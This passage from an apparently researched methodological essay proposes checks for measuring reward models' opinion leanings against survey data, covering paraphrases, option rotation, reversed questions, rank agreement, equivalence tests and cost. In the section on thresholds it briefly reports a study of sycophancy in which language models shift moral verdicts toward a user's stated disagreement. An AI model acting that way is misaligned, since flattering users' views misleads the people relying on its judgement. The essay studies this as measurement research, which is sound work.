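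Even the practical interpretation assumes that A leads by as much in the replies a chatbot actually writes as it does among survey options. If longer replies earn two extra points, training will mostly push the chatbot to write longer replies, which it can do without changing its views. This interpretation is still the most useful of the three for developers, because it can be right even if reward models have no general leaning. For now, though, the mechanism is plausible but the effect has not been demonstrated.

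### When the annotators' own preferences are unstable

Developers often describe a reward model as a summary of what its annotators prefer. Annotators are the people who compare or rate responses for the training data. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these ratings don't reflect a settled preference. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Drawing on the research about stored and constructed attitudes covered earlier, they argue that some annotators have a real view, while others form a preference on the spot, misread the task, or have no preference and answer only because the task requires it.

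To test this, the researchers looked for people in PRISM who had rated the same reply to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases where the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated a chatbot's response to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no preference, 14 a constructed preference, four a mistake, and one a real but unsettled view.

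These figures can't show how common unstable preferences are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected the cases for being inconsistent. The categories also depend on their reading of each case. Of the 44 cases, 18 were greetings, thanks and the like, and only four involved moral or political values, so the sample provides little evidence about the kind of question used in opinion polls.

Ghafouri and colleagues' second dataset, PluriHarms, is more relevant. It contains 100 annotators' ratings of how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of requests they considered equivalent and checked whether each annotator rated both requests in a pair alike.

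| Pair of requests | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' education at Goldman Sachs | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The share of people who gave the two requests very different ratings was about the same for the app as for the reactor, but the changes cancelled out in the app's average, while the reactor's average fell by 15 points. It is debatable whether the two reactor requests are equivalent, since one is about ignoring alarms and the other is about maximising power output, which sounds more like an engineering goal.

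A follow-up survey tested two pairs of reworded requests on 15 new participants. The average shift was 17.7 points, and it was statistically significant for one of the two pairs. With so few participants, the survey at most suggests that the effect exists outside the original data. The average shift is also hard to reconcile with the reported finding that only two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more.

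Ghafouri and colleagues also found that leaving out the less consistent PluriHarms annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average than the others. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness. However, people who rate nearly everything close to 100 may appear consistent because they have little room to vary. If so, removing the others would not necessarily bring the data closer to what people think.

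The effect on a reward model depends on whether the instability is random. Suppose 40% of annotators' choices are coin flips, and the rest favor response A over response B 75% of the time. A then wins 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 65% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, its lead in reward falls from 1.10 points to 0.62. A still ranks above B, but the opinion distribution becomes flatter, which can change the alignment scores. If every choice were a coin flip, a reward model with enough data would learn no difference between the responses.

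Constructed preferences are less of a problem than they may seem. Someone who favours A in three contexts out of four has a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be reasonable. The reward model learns something like an average over the contexts in its training data. It gives the same text the same score every time, so its scores can suggest a far firmer preference than the people it learned from actually have.

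Systematic effects of wording are more serious because more data does not remove them. If annotators react to the word "alarms" rather than to the danger of the request, a reward model can learn to do the same. Its scores could be perfectly repeatable and still reflect a preference that the annotators would reject if they saw two wordings of the same request side by side.

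## Which checks should an opinion benchmark have to pass?

The protocol below combines six checks because no single check can detect every kind of error in measuring a reward model's opinions. No published study appears to have run all six on a reward model.

| Check | What the researcher does | Failure it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | Scores each item in the pollster's wording and in four new ones | Results that depend on one phrasing |
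| Polarity reversal | Asks the opposite question, where one exists | A preference for an answer word |
| Rotation | Moves every option through every position | A preference for a place in the list |
| Listed and unlisted prompts | Scores the answers with and without the list of options | Scores that depend on the list itself |
| Baselines without opinions | Ranks the human groups against flat, shuffled and rescaled rewards | Group rankings that need no opinion to explain them |
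| Second measure | Tests the same leaning with other material, such as full replies | A leaning that appears only in survey options |

### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

Paraphrasing can change a question's meaning, in which case a consistent model should change its answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* when they used GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, to rewrite Pew questions from OpinionQA. Some of these questions are sentence fragments that make sense only with their response options. When GPT-5.6-Sol received one such fragment alone, it misread the question and produced five versions that did not fit the original options. When it also received the options, all five versions were usable.

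The same fragments cause problems in unlisted prompts, which leave out the options. A researcher should rewrite them as complete questions before comparing listed and unlisted prompts, or exclude them from the comparison.

Liu, Xu and colleagues first used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to turn each paraphrase and its original into lists of numbers, and kept paraphrases with a similarity of at least 0.80 out of 1. They then used Qwen3-8B to check whether the original options still made sense as answers. For four questions, fewer than five paraphrases passed, so the researchers wrote the rest by hand.

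These filters catch obvious errors but let some poor questions through. In a later step, the researchers replaced words with synonyms and used only similarity to decide which results to keep. One question that asked people to choose the statement closer to their own views became "Please elect the statement that more nearly reflects your personal views." A rewording that changes "allow" to "forbid" could pass both filters, because it keeps most of the original words and can still be answered "yes" or "no."

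People should compare each paraphrase with the original and reject it if a respondent would have any reason to answer differently. They should do this before anyone sees the reward scores. Otherwise a researcher could drop the paraphrases that happen to change the result.

### Human answers to only one wording

Pew has human answers only to the questions as it worded them. This affects the alignment score, but not the flip rate or any other comparison of a reward model with itself. The headline alignment score should therefore use the original wording. Scoring the paraphrases against the same human data then shows how much the result depends on the wording given to the reward model.

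People might also have answered the paraphrase differently. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models that simulate survey respondents, compares changes in the model's answers under paraphrase with changes in people's answers, and counts both too much and too little stability as errors. A reward model isn't meant to imitate a respondent's inconsistency, so perfect stability isn't a fault in itself. But if a reward model's scores shifted as much as Americans' answers did in 1983 when "forbid" replaced "allow", the shift alone wouldn't show that the scores were less meaningful than the poll.

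Starting with published split-ballot experiments would be cheap, since they already include human answers to both versions of a question. New experiments cost more because a pollster needs about 1,570 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift in an evenly divided population.

### Reversed questions and a second measure

A questionnaire with all its items worded in the same direction can make a model that agrees with everything look consistent. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark of cultural values, describes a test of this by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 language models. Scores on items worded in opposite directions should correlate negatively, and in people they did (−0.69 to −0.82), but in the language models the correlations were positive (+0.61 to +0.81). A standard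 measure of reliability was as high as 0.96 for questionnaires worded in one direction, but fell towards zero or below for balanced ones.

Half the items on a reward model benchmark should therefore have a reversed version, or as many as the subject matter allows. The reversed versions have no human data, so they shouldn't count toward the alignment score. The sum and difference of the leads under the two questions are used to separate a judgement from a word preference.

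The second measure should differ from the poll in more than its wording. Didenko and colleagues also describe *STONIC*, a 2026 study that compared the values language models expressed on a questionnaire with those they expressed when completing situations in free text. The median rank correlation between the two within the same model was 0.04. For a reward model, paired political statements or full replies with opposing views would work as the second measure if the texts on both sides are of similar quality.

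### What an average over orders can hide

Averaging the rewards over rotations can remove a position preference, but the average does not show how strong that preference was.

Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found that averaging over swapped labels can hide a language model's preference for one label. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas, each with two defensible choices, and swapped the labels A and B in half of the 40 runs. For one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 40 runs, regardless of which choice had that label. Its average was therefore exactly 0.50, the same as for a model with evenly balanced views.

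Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of items on which a model favours the same letter under both labellings of the options, alongside any index of commitment. DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured the same letter in all 18 dilemmas and scored 0.06 on an index from 0 to 1, which looks like neutrality. When the researchers used a different connection to the model and let it reason first, the share fell to 22% and the index rose to 0.63. They don't treat the higher score as the model's true value, but it shows that the lower one didn't measure the model's values. Some same-letter results will occur by chance, and they estimate the share at 34% for a model with no preference.

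A reward model could fail in the same way. If it gave five points to whichever option came first and ignored the content, every option would have the same average reward across rotations, and the opinion distribution would be flat. A flat distribution can get a high alignment score against a divided population, so the benchmark should report how often the same position wins in every rotation.

### Counting the flips

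An average over items can also hide changes in individual items. In this invented example, a reward model answers five yes-or-no items in two formats, and each score is one minus the gap between the model's share of yes answers and the human share.

| Item | Human share for "yes" | Model, format A | Model, format B | Score A | Score B | Top answer flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Yes |
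| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | No |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | No |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 3 of 5 |

The alignment score is 0.88 in both formats, although the model's preferred answer changed on 60% of the items.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked language models whether actions were morally wrong or acceptable, and swapped the order of the two answers. For one version of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, the average change in the probability of "wrong" was only 0.12. But the standard deviation across items was 0.56, so the swap had a large effect on many items, raising the probability for some and lowering it for others.

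The share of items that ever flip rises with the number of formats tested. If each of 19 new formats had an independent 5% chance of changing the top option, about 62% of items would flip at least once. Researchers should therefore report both this share and the average flip rate between the original format and each new one. Alongside these, they should report the flip rate from rescoring identical text in different batches and the typical lead of the top option.

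For option order, Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show how to split the bias into two parts. Their starting point is a common measure of bias, the standard deviation of how often a model chooses each position. If every option appears equally often in every position, then

uneven use of positions = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate here is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order of the responses. The positional skew is how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across positions. A question whose answer never changes adds the same number of choices to every position, so only questions whose answers change can make the total uneven.

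Suppose one reward model flips on 60% of items with a skew of 0.05, and another flips on 10% with a skew of 0.30. Both have a bias of 0.03, but the first flips often with little overall lean, while the second flips rarely and strongly favours certain positions when it does.

The distinction matters when a researcher tries to correct the bias. Ok and colleagues tested 41 versions of open language models on 12 benchmarks with known answers. Dividing out each model's preference for certain letters reduced the skew but removed almost none of the flips. Combining each order with its reverse removed about a third of the flips, partly by making the model settle on the same wrong answer. Opinion items have no answer key to reveal such errors, so a lower flip rate doesn't show that the corrected answer is better.

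### Agreement between rankings

Claims about relative alignment depend on the order of the human groups, which can survive many flips. The usual summary of agreement between several rankings is Kendall's W. If m formats each rank n groups, then

W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each group's rank total and the average rank total. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical. Tied ranks need a small correction. Random rankings give an average of 1/m instead of 0, so the same W means different things with two formats and with twenty. Like the Friedman statistic, W converts into an average Spearman correlation, (m × W − 1) / (m − 1), which is easier to interpret.

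Researchers disagree about how high W should be. Didenko and colleagues ranked 20 language models on two scales of cultural values, and compared the rankings when the models gave advice, acted as agents, chose for someone else or judged other people's behaviour. W was 0.74 on one scale and 0.51 on the other. Because both values were well above chance, they concluded that the rankings were stable. Trhlik and colleagues found an average W of 0.66 in an exploratory analysis of nine models in five contexts, and concluded that the rankings depended on context.

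Didenko and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the standard of comparison, since their study used random rankings and the other used identical ones. The models that Trhlik and colleagues ranked also had nearly equal scores, so small changes could easily reorder them. The human groups in Santurkar and colleagues' study were similarly close, so the stricter standard, identical rankings, is more suitable for relative alignment. A W of 0.51 across four rankings is an average correlation of only 0.35, and a ranking of human groups that changed that much between wordings would be of little use.

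A single W can also hide which positions are stable. In the GYROval results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both scales, while the model T-lite moved between 4th and 19th on one scale. For reward models, researchers should report each human group's highest and lowest rank across formats.

Rankings can stay stable across question formats even when the underlying scores change. The average share of secular or emancipative answers was 0.57 when the models acted as agents and 0.80 when they judged other people. A similar change in a reward model could leave relative alignment intact but make any claim about absolute alignment depend on the format.

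High agreement can also come from a flaw that all the formats share. GYROval kept the options in a fixed order in its main run, and the secular or emancipative answer came second in 129 of the 141 items where the researchers could identify it automatically. A model biased toward second options would look secular and emancipative in every role. An earlier pilot found no substantial order effect, but its surviving records do not include the sample size or the effect size. Didenko and colleagues plan to repeat part of the study with both orders.

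### Separating the model, the item and the format

A variance decomposition separates the variation in scores into differences between models, differences between items, and variation that appears only when the format changes. A format change may shift all of a model's items together, as a preference for the first option might, or it may affect each item differently.

If a researcher averages over n items and f formats, the error variance that the choice of format adds to a model's average is

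V(shared format effect) / f + V(item-specific format effect) / (n × f)

where V stands for variance. Suppose the shared effect has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the item-specific effect has one of 0.10.

| Items | Formats | Typical error in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 493 | 1 | 0.0205 |
| 986 | 1 | 0.0203 |
| 493 | 5 | 0.0092 |

Doubling the number of items barely reduces the error, because the format affects all of them. Using five formats more than halves the error. Paraphrasing mostly produces item-specific effects, since each item has its own paraphrases, whereas option order, labels and the presence of a list apply to the whole survey. A long benchmark with one layout is therefore better protected against an odd phrasing than against an odd layout.

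### Intervals and equivalence tests

Answers to different versions of the same item are not independent evidence. GYROval has 225 rows, and most models answered each row 30 times, for 6,750 answers per model. Didenko and colleagues calculate that treating these answers as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small, so they resampled whole items instead.

For a reward model, the researcher would draw 493 items at random from the 493, allowing repeats, keep every format of each chosen item, and rank the groups again. Repeating this 2,000 times gives an interval for the gap between any two groups. Intervals for W can come out too low because resampling adds noise to the rankings, and two of the twelve W intervals in GYROval did not contain the original estimate. Pew often asks several questions about one subject, so resampling whole subjects would be safer than resampling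 individual items.

An interval also makes it possible to test whether a format effect is small, which an ordinary significance test cannot do. In an equivalence test, the researcher first sets a margin, the largest change that would not matter. The two formats pass if the 90% confidence interval for their average difference lies entirely within the margin:

−margin < average difference ± 1.645 × standard error < margin

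*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) applied this method, with a margin of two percentage points, to eight language models taking the US law school admission test. None of the models showed a significant difference between three prompts on 1,037 questions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 also passed all nine equivalence comparisons, but the two smallest models passed none because their answers varied too much to rule out a two-point difference.

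The main exam had only 77 questions, too few for an equivalence test with that margin. One of the small models scored between 53% and 70% depending on the prompt, a significant difference that disappeared on the larger set. A short test can therefore show a spurious effect as well as miss a real one. Ku also reports that shuffling the answer choices had no meaningful effect on performance, although the average score could stay the same even if individual answers changed.

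A test of relative alignment should measure the change in the gap between two groups' alignment scores. If the claim rests on a gap of 0.02, a margin of 0.01 is reasonable, because a change of that size could not reverse the groups' order. Suppose a new format changes the gap on each item by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the average change over 493 items is 0.002. The interval runs from −0.005 to 0.009, which is within the margin, so the format passes. With 100 items, the interval would extend about 0.016 on either side of the average, and the format could not pass. Even if the average change were zero, the test would need at least 271 items for the format to pass.

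### Which thresholds are conventions?

Huang and Cai used a reliability test to decide which language models to include in their main comparison. They measured how readily a model changed its verdict on each of 240 moral accounts when a user disagreed, then checked whether the same accounts produced the largest effects in both answer orders. They included a model only if its median reliability across orders was at least 0.5 and its answers moved toward the user's opinion by at least 0.10 on average.

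The results for Apertus v1 8B show why a benchmark needs to check both wording and answer order. Their reliability was 0.98 between two wordings of the user's opinion, but only 0.09 between the two answer orders.

A rule like this can keep meaningless results out of a benchmark, but its exact threshold is a choice. The table lists the thresholds in the 2026 studies and the main reason to be cautious about each.

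| Threshold | Used by | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of at least 0.80 for a paraphrase | Liu, Xu and colleagues | They took it from earlier work, and it lets through awkward sentences |
| Reliability of at least 0.5 across orders | Huang and Cai | It requires a correlation of only 0.33 between the two orders |
| Noise-to-signal ratio of at most 1 | Nguyen and Ahmad | It depends on which other models are in the study and on how the noise is combined |
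| Margin of two percentage points | Ku | It suits exam scores, but 0.02 is as large as many gaps between human groups |

Measured reliability can also depend on the scale. Huang and Cai calculated it from both probabilities and log-odds, and the choice changed the verdict in 7 of 36 cases. For the OLMo-3 model mentioned above, reliability was −0.13 with probabilities and 0.81 with log-odds. Reward models raise the same choice, because differences between rewards are on the log-odds scale and the shares in an opinion distribution are probabilities. Researchers should choose the scale before seeing the results, or report both.

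Chidichimo and colleagues reject a universal pass mark. They recommend reporting each test separately, and require anyone claiming equivalence to choose a tolerance that suits the intended use before testing. Survey researchers have a similar dispute about comparing countries. According to Didenko and colleagues, Christian Welzel and others argue that requiring a questionnaire to work identically everywhere is too strict, while Bart Meuleman and others reply that ignoring the differences distorts the conclusions.

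It seems better to set a separate margin for each claim, because the same change in a score can invalidate one conclusion without affecting another. A minimum standard is still useful for clear failures. Liu, Xu and colleagues found that three base language models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, whatever the subject. The researchers left these answers out of their analysis of values.

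### The cost

Reward models are cheap to poll. If all 493 items had four options, the listed prompts would need

493 items × 4 options × 4 orders × 5 wordings × 7 models = 276,080 scorings

Unlisted prompts have no order to vary, so they would add 69,020 texts. Reversing every item in four orders would add another 55,216, for a total of about 400,000. At roughly 100 tokens per text, one data-centre GPU could score them all with models of about 7 billion parameters in a few hours. The baselines need no further scoring.

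Checking the paraphrases would take longer. With four per item, there would be 1,972 to check, which would take one person about 33 hours at one minute each. Each benchmark would need this check only once, and later studies could reuse the paraphrases.

### Matching the checks to the claim

A claim about one item needs evidence from that item, because stable averages over the other 492 items don't show whether its answer is stable. Someone who reports that a reward model favors the answer that robots will take over people's jobs should test every order of the four options in all five wordings, which takes 480 scorings per model, and add a reversed question. The answer should score highest in nearly all the formats, by a margin larger than the differences that rescoring produces.

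A claim that reward models favour certain human groups can hold even if individual answers flip between formats, as long as the flips cancel out. To support the claim, a benchmark must show that different formats rank the groups similarly, compute confidence intervals by resampling items, and run an equivalence test on the gaps that matter. It must also include baselines without opinions, because a flat model, which scores every answer the same, would still produce a ranking of the groups that passes every test of wording and order.

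Forecasting what a language model will say after training requires a training experiment and not just a poll, as work by Liu, Xu and colleagues shows. They trained three language models on answers to Pew questions and varied how many of the answers matched each of two groups. The effect of the same mixture depended on the training method and on the views a model already had. When the training included a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, no mixture in the final stage restored an even balance in some models that started with a strong political leaning. They rewarded answers by a fixed rule, so they did not test reward models.

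A direct test of an opinion benchmark should train copies of one language model with several reward models, then measure the changes in the copies' survey answers and full replies. Several reward models are needed because any two differ in more than their opinions. The benchmark would have some predictive value if its forecasts were closer to the actual changes than a forecast of no change.
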